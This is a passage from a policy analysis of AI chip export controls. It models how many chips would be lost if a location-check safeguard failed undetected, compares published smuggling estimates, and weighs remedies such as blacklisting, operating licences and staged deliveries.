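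## How much computing power an undetected failure would expose

Smugglers would get some chips whatever BIS decided, so only some of the chips they took after a safeguard failed would be a result of the bargain. In an earlier example with 20,000 chips a year, no extra sales were justified if the safeguard had more than about a one-in-five chance of failing undetected. A general version of that calculation shows which numbers the result depends on.

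### The break-even chance of failure

Compare two policies over a year. Under tight limits, BIS lets N₀ chips into a group of countries and smugglers divert a share d₀ of them. Under the bargain, BIS allows N chips, all with a safeguard. Smugglers divert a share d while the safeguard works, and a larger share d′ if someone has defeated it unnoticed. The chance of that failure is p. The expected losses are:

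tight limits: N₀ × d₀

bargain: N × [(1 − p) × d + p × d′]

The bargain loses fewer chips if the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by N and collecting the terms in p gives:

d + p × (d′ − d) < N₀ × d₀ / N

p < (N₀ × d₀ / N − d) / (d′ − d)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of failure. If p is higher, BIS should expect to lose more chips under the bargain than under tight limits.

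Suppose that tight limits allow 100,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 10% of them. The bargain allows 500,000, the yearly figure in the draft deal with the UAE. A working safeguard cuts the diverted share to 1%, and a defeated one lets it return to 10%. All of these shares are assumptions. The break-even chance is:

(100,000 × 10% / 500,000 − 1%) / (10% − 1%) = 1% / 9% ≈ 11%

Tight limits lose 10,000 chips a year. The bargain loses 5,000 a year while the safeguard works and 50,000 a year once it has failed. The bargain therefore loses 5,000 fewer chips than tight limits in a year when the safeguard works and 40,000 more in a year when it has failed, so it takes eight working years to make up for one failed year.

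The result is worse if officials trust the safeguard and relax their other checks. If the diverted share then rises to 20%, a bad year loses 100,000 chips, 90,000 more than under tight limits. BIS would need 18 good years for each bad one to break even, so the break-even chance of a bad year falls to about 5%.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Defeated safeguard lets 20% through | 5% |
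| Bargain allows 200,000 chips, not 500,000 | 44% |
| Bargain allows 1 million chips | 0% |
| Working safeguard still lets 2% through | 0% |
| Smugglers take only 5% under tight limits | 0% |

A result of 0% means that the bargain loses at least as many chips as tight limits would, even if the safeguard never fails. For example, if 1 million chips are sold and a working safeguard lets 1% through, 10,000 chips are lost, as many as under the limits. Doubling sales leaves a lot of room for error, but multiplying them by five leaves little. A supporter of the bargain could reasonably ask BIS to start with the smaller increase.

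### Eighteen months unnoticed

The loss also depends on how long a failure goes undetected, which the yearly comparison does not show. If 500,000 chips are exported each year and smugglers take 10% of them, a failure undetected for six months loses 25,000 chips, and one undetected for 18 months loses 75,000. Under tight limits, the loss over the same 18 months would have been 15,000, so the bargain accounts for the other 60,000.

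Discovery does not return the chips. In the example of 2,000 diverted chips, the exposure of 3,000 chip-years counted only the time before anyone noticed. Suppose that a chip lasts five years and that smugglers took the 75,000 chips new and at a steady rate. On the day of discovery they have held each chip for nine months on average, so it has 4.25 years left:

75,000 × 4.25 ≈ 320,000 chip-years

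The chips had provided only about 56,000 chip-years before discovery, and about 85% of the computing power they will ever supply was still to come. With six months to discovery, about 119,000 chip-years would remain.

| | Tight limits | Bargain, safeguard working | Bargain, 10% diverted | Bargain, 20% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips lost in 6 months | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Chips lost in 18 months | 15,000 | 7,500 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
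| Chip-years left in them after 18 months | 64,000 | 32,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 |

The five-year life is an assumption too. If the chips lasted three years, the 75,000 would hold about 169,000 chip-years at discovery.

The stolen chips would also count for less as everyone else bought better ones. *AI chips*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If a stolen chip's value halves at the same pace, the 320,000 chip-years are worth only about 80,000 at the chips' value on the day of discovery, and more than half of that 80,000 falls in the first year. This discount makes less sense for a military laboratory with a fixed problem to solve than for a developer racing to build the best model, because the laboratory's chips would do the same work as before.

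Time to discovery also affects how reliable the safeguard has to be. Over many years, p is the share of time that the safeguard spends broken without BIS knowing. If it works for F years on average and then stays broken unnoticed for T years:

p = T / (F + T)

Keeping p below 11% requires the safeguard's average working time between failures (F) to be at least eight times as long as BIS takes to notice a failure (T). If BIS takes 18 months, the safeguard has to work for 12 years on average between failures. If BIS takes six months, four years is enough. If a defeated safeguard lets 20% through, those figures become 27 years and nine years.

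The alleged Super Micro scheme ran for about 29 months before prosecutors filed charges. It did not involve a location check, but if a defeated check took as long to discover, the check would have to work for about 19 years between failures. Security features in a commercial chip seem unlikely to last that long, since researchers have already broken attestation on some data-centre processors. Discovering failures sooner is probably easier than building a safeguard that holds for decades.

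### Estimates of how many chips smugglers already take

The break-even chance depends on how much smuggling would happen anyway, which nobody has measured. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security study, gives the best-known estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

The estimate splits smuggling into two routes and each route into factors, such as the number of sellers in China and the number of chips each seller handles in a year. It takes likely values for these factors from press investigations and repeats the calculation many times with different draws of those values.

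Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in all. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on these sites, so they treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and much higher estimate. It estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (660,000 H100-equivalents) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The actual number of smuggled chips was about 466,000.

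For one of its two estimates of the total, Epoch added up the chips that court cases and press reports described as leaving the legal supply chain, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that, and no court has fully tested either one. Records showed that Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

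It then scaled up the known cases to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends more on this assumption than on any other. At a 10% detection rate, each chip known to have been smuggled implies ten smuggled in total, compared with 1.25 at 80%.

The second method counted sellers in China and their sales, much as Grunewald and Fist had, and used many of the same values. According to Epoch AI, another estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the China newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure. The studies therefore agree partly because they share assumptions.

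Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone at about $32,000 a chip, roughly the price Epoch's figures imply for the Super Micro and Megaspeed servers. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since customs agencies can record the same shipment differently when it passes through a third place.

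The highest figure comes from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided that figure by the power rating of a single chip to get 1.5 million Blackwell chips, or 2.1 million H200s. But a data centre also has to power the rest of each server and the network. At about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, close to the rate at the largest Blackwell site in the United States, the same estimate gives about 870,000 chips.

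| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 870,000 to 2.1 million chips | Not given |

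Public records show very little of the illicit chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months. It also found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total, or perhaps 450 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Taiwanese prosecutors say 74 servers were smuggled to China, which would hold about 600 chips if each had eight.

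The 75,000 chips in the worked example amount to 50,000 a year, a little over a third of Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 and less than a fifth of Epoch's for 2025. Ordinary smugglers could move that many. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Epoch put that at about 24,000 chips, which is about twice the monthly rate in the example. Grunewald told Transformer that one shipment could contain 10,000 chips, so eight shipments of that size would be more than enough.

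No one could detect a failure of this size from the published estimates. Epoch's range for 2025 spans more than 600,000 chips, so an extra 50,000 would not be noticeable. BIS would have to discover the failure from the chips or the people involved.

The estimates give a rough check on the 10% diversion rate assumed under tight limits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. If smuggled chips are a further 3% and all passed through those other countries, smugglers took 3 of every 21 chips sent there, or about 14%. Replacing both 10% figures in the formula with 14% raises the break-even chance from 11% to about 14%. Using the ends of Epoch's range gives results from roughly 6% to 17%.

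This estimate is crude, because the dates do not match exactly and the 18% covers Europe and Japan, where diversion is probably rare. The share would be higher in the countries smugglers use most. At Megaspeed, the missing chips were 37% of imports.

### Against the largest training clusters

The computing power of 75,000 chips depends on their model. Epoch's figures for the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases imply that a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, measured by 8-bit arithmetic, so 75,000 Blackwells would equal about 190,000 H100s. The reports on G42's purchases imply a higher ratio of three to five H100s per Blackwell.

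Epoch AI also tracks the largest AI data centres and estimates their capacity in the same unit. The record capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

| Chips or site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 75,000 lost chips, if all are H100s | 75,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Colossus 1 in Tennessee, September 2024, then the largest | 100,000 |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site, January 2026 | 130,000 |
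| 75,000 lost chips, if all are Blackwells | about 190,000 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025, then the largest | 200,000 |
| Stargate UAE, projected for December 2026 | 250,000 |
| Meta's Prometheus, May 2026, then the largest | 760,000 |

If the lost chips were Blackwells, they would nearly match the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025, but would equal only a quarter of the largest in May 2026. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, based on a September 2026 post by Elon Musk, so the 75,000 lost chips would be about 14% of that number. An even larger site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

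Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better comparison for China. Huawei broke ground there in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site's Huawei chips had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). If the stolen chips were H100s, 18 months of undetected failure would give restricted users about as much computing power as Huawei took nearly three years to assemble there. If they were Blackwells, it would be more than twice as much.

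For China as a whole, the gain would be modest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies use through the cloud. The 75,000 Blackwells would add about 7%, and 75,000 H100s would add about 3%. BIS approved nearly 12 times that number of chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, though few may have arrived.

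The effect on training depends on the size of the job. Suppose a model needs 100,000 H100s for 100 days. If one developer held all 75,000 Blackwells and could connect them well, it could train that model in about 53 days. But Epoch AI projected that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If such a run took 100 days on that many chips, it would take more than three and a half years on the 75,000 Blackwells, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

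One developer would probably not hold all of the chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A 300-chip cluster cannot train a frontier model, but it is useful for training smaller models, running finished ones and testing ideas. But a company the size of Alibaba, which denies reports that it was a customer in the Super Micro case, could use tens of thousands of chips together.

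The comparison with the largest sites may also overstate the computing power that American companies have for training. Epoch AI cautions that a data centre does not necessarily use all its chips for one training run. The companies that own these sites serve millions of customers from them, so the number of chips available for training may be much smaller than the total.

### What the formula leaves out

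The formula counts only chips, but the bargain also brings in revenue. Selling 500,000 chips a year instead of 100,000 would bring in almost $12 billion more, at an estimated $29,000 per GB300. If the chance of failure were 20%, well above the break-even point, the bargain would lose an average of 14,000 chips a year, 4,000 more than tight limits would. Each extra chip lost would correspond to about $2.9 million in extra sales. An administration that wants to fund American chipmakers might knowingly accept that trade, and the formula cannot show that doing so would be wrong.

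Lost influence is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many of the customers BIS turned away could buy from China instead. For now, few could. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Washington would therefore lose less influence by holding back sales today than if Huawei had chips to spare. This shortage also makes smuggled Nvidia chips more valuable in China.

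Differences in chip quality can reverse the result. Suppose tight limits allow only H100s, while the bargain allows Blackwells. Under the limits, smugglers still get 10,000 H100s a year. Under the bargain, a working safeguard lets through 5,000 Blackwells, which have the computing power of 12,500 H100s. The bargain then loses more computing power even if the safeguard never fails. A regulator who allowed five times as many chips and a newer generation would have to count both changes.

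The formula leaves out remote access, so it never counts a rented chip as diverted. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The formula's most serious omission is that safeguards can fail on many chips at once. It gives an average loss, but if every chip relies on the same firmware and the same kind of key, the actual loss in a year is either 5,000 or 50,000 chips. If BIS instead used ten unrelated safeguards, each on 50,000 chips and each with a 10% chance of failure, the average would still be 9,500 chips a year. The chance of losing more than 18,000 would be about 7%, and the chance of losing 50,000 would be negligible, compared with 10% under one shared safeguard.

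The chance of failure may also rise with sales, because an attacker can spread the fixed cost of finding a flaw over more chips. If it does, the formula makes the largest increases in sales look better than they are, because it treats p and N as independent.

A shared flaw would also expose chips from earlier shipments, because someone who had learned to copy the keys could use the same method on them. After three years at 500,000 a year, 1.5 million chips would be abroad. If smugglers took 10% of them, they would have 150,000, three times what the formula gives for a year of failure.

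## What can be done once a failure is discovered

When BIS finds that a safeguard has failed, it can stop further shipments, but it has no tested way to shut down the chips that smugglers have already taken. In the earlier example of an 18-month failure, the 75,000 lost chips still had about 85% of their lifetime computing left to do when BIS found out.

The Gulf agreements and supporters of the Chip Security Act both rely on Washington's power to withhold the next shipment, while those who want firm limits on exports assume that lost chips cannot be recovered. Remote disabling could do the most to stop a stolen chip from being used, but chipmakers oppose it.

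### From a failed check to a response

A location check only provides information about where a chip is, because the exchange with a landmark server does not affect whether the chip runs. Infobae pointed out that the Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is read-only, so it cannot switch chips off either.

Any response therefore depends on people, who can be slow. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS did not put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 2026, 17 months later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

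### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Chips already gone | Future shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Halting deliveries | No effect | Stops them, if every seller takes part |
| Revoking licences or blacklisting the buyer | No direct effect | Stops lawful sales to that buyer |
| Withdrawing software updates | Makes them less useful over several years | Makes theft slightly less attractive |
| Refusing repairs and spare parts | Removes perhaps 2% of them | Makes theft slightly less attractive |
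| Penalties on the seller | No effect | Gives sellers a reason to be careful |
| Pressure on the host state | May recover those still in the country | Can tighten local controls |
| Remote disabling | Could stop them within weeks or months | Makes theft much less profitable |

Halting deliveries is the quickest remedy. If 500,000 chips ship each year and smugglers take 10%, they get about 4,200 more chips for each month of delay. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspectors could not get access to some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). It was sensible to treat the lack of access as a warning, but a buyer cut off by one company can still go to another chipmaker or a distributor.

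**Revoking a licence or blacklisting the buyer** closes that gap because it applies to every seller under US export rules. BIS also does not have to prove a theft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS listed the seven companies for a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have essentially no effect, because BIS had left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most powerful chips, so the listing probably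 does stop lawful sales of them to Megaspeed.

But it leaves Megaspeed with the chips it already has. In April, Megaspeed's data-centre landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough power for about 40,000 Blackwell chips. Eviction does not return the chips to the seller, and it may force the owner to move them, which gives smugglers an opportunity.

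BIS has somewhat more power over chips that are still on site, because its November 2026 rule on remote access also covers data centres that already serve Chinese companies. But the penalty for missing the licence deadline is a restriction on future exports, which would matter little to an operator that already had all the chips it needed. G42 and the other approved Emirati buyers have no licences to revoke, so BIS would have to take them off its list.

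**Withdrawing software updates** works slowly. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman compares AI chips with the American F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that Washington can cut off. The comparison is weaker for stolen chips, because they are easier to hide from the supplier than jets, and a smuggler can copy a driver from any lawful owner and keep running old software for years. Cutting off a whole site could also backfire, because Nvidia would use a firmware update to repair a broken location check on the chips that remained.

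**Refusing repairs and spare parts** would do even less. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year given earlier, about 1,400 of the 75,000 stolen chips, or roughly 2%, would break over their remaining life. Large liquid-cooled racks may need more maintenance than single chips, but a local workshop could do some of that work.

Chipmaking machines depend much more on their makers' engineers than AI chips do, so refusing to service them is a stronger threat. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators nonetheless softened the Match Act's ban on such servicing. Companies would instead need American permission to service restricted tools.

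The seller is often the only party left to penalize, because the shell companies that import the chips disappear. The House text of June 2026 would not direct Commerce to apply the safeguard requirements to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC. In practice, Nvidia, AMD and the exporters would carry most of the risk.

A fine deters only if it is large enough to make up for the cases nobody catches. Epoch AI's median assumption was that 25% of diversion is detected. At that rate, a seller who cared only about money would need to expect a fine of at least four times the profit from a diverted sale to be deterred.

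Heavy fines can also give sellers a reason not to look for diverted chips. When Senator McCormick asked Huang about Nvidia's rapid growth in Singapore, Huang said that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do", and McCormick asked whether he was even trying (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A better rule would punish sellers most for failing to check for diversion or report it, and go easier on those who find and report it.

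**Pressure on the host state** is the only conventional remedy that might bring chips back, since local police can seize chips still in the country. No friendly government can seize them once they are in China. Washington can threaten import restrictions and further blacklistings. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those records would help BIS find missing chips, whether or not American pressure prompted the requirement.

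### Customers that are costly to punish

A halt also hurts honest buyers. If smugglers take 10% of deliveries, BIS holds back nine legitimate chips for every one it keeps from smugglers. At an estimated $29,000 per chip, a one-month halt to sales of 500,000 chips a year would delay about $1.2 billion of sales. Most of the buyers would be American if the chips were divided as in the draft deal with the UAE.

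BIS could halt only G42's share, which would cost much less. It would still anger a government that has promised $1.4 trillion of investment and fought beside the United States against Iran. American officials might hesitate to do that if their only evidence were a few unanswered pings.

A large customer can also threaten to buy elsewhere permanently. Huang told senators that cutting off a country like China would immediately concede 40% to 60% of the world to it, and that "you'll never be allowed to win it back". He gave no basis for the numbers, and he was talking about a larger market than any Gulf buyer offers. Still, officials would hear a version of this argument from any chipmaker whose deliveries they were about to stop.

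Sellers can contact those officials too. According to Infobae, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The contact may not have caused the move, since the Justice Department would normally handle a criminal case.

The threat to stop selling gets weaker as sales grow. A country that buys 500,000 chips a year has more to offer in return for leniency than one that buys 5,000, including investments, alliances and American data center tenants. It may also have enough chips already to wait out a dispute.

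### The dispute over remote disabling

A thief can defeat a kill switch by keeping the chip offline, so the shutdown command cannot reach it. An operating licence that the chip has to keep renewing is harder to evade, because a chip kept offline cannot renew it and stops working when the licence runs out.

Foster's planned 2027 bill would require a licence of this kind. The House text of the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require any disabling feature, but a later administration could try to use the department's other enforcement powers.

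Nvidia says it objects to kill switches because they would help hackers. The earlier example of an attack on a licence server shows that this worry is reasonable for operating licences too.

Foreign buyers have a different reason to object. Kellerman argues that letting BIS, or companies acting for it, track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. Even Aarne and Petrie, who favour stronger hardware, warn that if one bloc of countries built the licence mechanism for another bloc's chips, it might hide a flaw in the mechanism and use it to restrict those chips.

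Using two processors, one from each bloc, as they suggest, would make secret misuse harder. But if the chip locks whenever the processors disagree, either bloc could still lock it by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

With a 90-day licence, the 75,000 stolen chips could supply at most about 18,500 chip-years after discovery, compared with 320,000 if nobody could stop them. That would cut the remaining loss by 94%, far more than any other remedy would.

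### Whether the licence would fail with the location check

That gain depends on the licence still working after someone has defeated the location check. For the location check, the chip signs its ping replies with its own secret key. The issuer signs the licence with a different key and the chip only checks that signature, so a thief who copies the chip's key cannot write licences.

But a smuggler can collect the licences. In the earlier example, someone moved 2,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips to Shenzhen and left ordinary computers with copied keys to answer in their place. These would pass the weekly ping, so the issuer would renew the licences, which the computers would forward to the chips. The licences would add no protection until somebody discovered the trick. A separate key for licence requests would not help, because the real chip could sign the request in Shenzhen and send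 it through the Gulf, and nobody would be timing that exchange.

After discovering the failure, the issuer could refuse to renew licences, and the copied keys could not renew them. It would not know which 2,000 chips had been stolen, so it would have to suspend the whole site or send an inspector first. The stolen chips would then stop working when their licences ran out.

This assumes that the thief copied the keys without gaining control of the chips. If he used a flaw that also let him change the firmware, he could remove the licence check too. If half of such thefts allowed this, the licence would save about 150,000 chip-years on average in the example, not 300,000.

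A different design would depend less on the chip's secret key. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which the chip itself times its exchanges with several landmark servers, and shuts down or limits itself outside its approved area. If the landmarks signed their replies, a stolen copy of the chip's key would be useless. To make a 60-millisecond reply in Shenzhen look like a 3-millisecond one, a thief would need to get a landmark's key or slow the chip's clock twentyfold.

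A wrong location reading under geofencing would stop an honest customer's work, whereas in an ordinary ping system it leads to a question for the owner. According to Kellerman, a start-up has located an H100 to within 500 km using ordinary Google and Nvidia services. That is precise enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen but far too coarse for a site near a border.

### Releasing an order in stages

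Most existing remedies affect future shipments, so they work best if BIS always has a shipment left to withhold. It could split an order of 500,000 chips into five lots of 100,000 and release each lot only after inspecting the earlier ones.

Take a case where the safeguard is broken from the start and smugglers steal 10% of every lot. If each inspection has a chance q of finding the theft, the average number of lots shipped is:

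1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + (1 − q)⁴

| Chance that an inspection finds the theft | Average lots shipped | Average chips lost | Chance that all five lots ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 28,000 | 24% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 14,000 | Under 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 10,000 | 0% |

The 0% row shows the result if BIS uses the defeated safeguard to decide whether to release the next lot. Every lot passes, so selling in stages does not reduce the loss. An inspection that always works would limit the loss to the first lot of 100,000 chips, even if smugglers stole all of them.

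A fairly good inspection can be small. If 10% of the chips are missing and an inspector picks 29 machines at random to run a calculation that only real AI chips could finish in time, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 95%. A corrupt inspector, or an owner who influences the choice of machines, would lower that chance.

Staged delivery protects poorly against a thief who behaves well through four inspections and steals after the fifth lot arrives. By then 500,000 chips are on site and BIS can withhold only future orders. A safeguard that broke after the fourth lot would also expose the 400,000 chips already delivered, so inspections would have to continue after the last delivery.

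The burden of inspections falls mostly on the buyer and the chipmaker, through delay. An order spread over a year leaves about ten weeks between lots, so an inspection that takes four weeks need not delay anything. If BIS ran four weeks late, it would hold up a lot worth about $2.9 billion. That lot would lose about 7% of its value, or $200 million, under the earlier assumption that a chip's value halves every nine months. The ten employees the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to add would cost $2.4 million a year, far less than the loss from one such delay, so it would make little sense to save money on inspectors.

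### Other terms BIS could set before shipping

**A cap tied to verified counts** is more flexible than fixed lots. BIS would set the number of unverified chips it could tolerate in a country or with one buyer, U, and allow:

next shipment = U − (chips shipped − chips verified)

Suppose U, the number of unverified chips allowed, is 100,000. If inspectors have verified 260,000 of 300,000 chips shipped, 40,000 are unverified and the buyer can receive 60,000 more. With a U of 20,000, sales to Megaspeed would have stopped well before the gap between its imports and Nvidia's count reached 50,000.

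The count has to start from the chips shipped. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied all the company's deployments and "counted every one". Even a perfect count of deployments would miss chips that the buyer never installed. This term burdens the buyer, who loses shipments when inspectors are slow, and BIS, which has to repeat counts before they go out of date.

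**Keeping inspections after software checks begin** prevents the worst case in the exposure model, in which officials relax their other checks and the share of chips diverted doubles. The government pays for the inspections unless BIS covers the cost with a fee. Charging $10 per chip on 500,000 chips a year would raise $5 million, enough for about 20 inspectors, and add less than 0.04% to the price of a GB300.

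**Independent audits** could test the safeguard as well as count the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a programme that would give security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack and test whether the devices disable themselves when someone tampers with them. BIS could require such a test before approving each new lot of chips. If researchers copied a key from a current chip, the next lot would wait until Nvidia had fixed the flaw. The delay and embarrassment would give chipmakers a strong reason to find flaws first.

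**A schedule of consequences** would set out in advance what happens when chips stop responding. For example, the owner might have 14 days to explain, and BIS might pause shipments after 30 days and presume diversion after 60. Nvidia has published no such schedule for the foreign neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence.

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia now reportedly have to sign up for the tool to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Nvidia could withhold that access unless it receives regular replies.

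The threshold would have to be set carefully, because chips also go silent for innocent reasons. In the earlier example, 150 of 100,000 honestly held chips were still offline after eight weeks. If BIS paused shipments when 500 were silent that long, a thief could steal about 350 chips without triggering a pause. A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts but would also stop more deliveries to honest owners.

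An automatic pause also makes it easier to act against a powerful customer. No official would have to decide to offend an ally over some missing replies, and a government that wanted an exception would have to ask for one. Because this term takes some influence away from the host state, a large buyer would probably resist it more than any other term.
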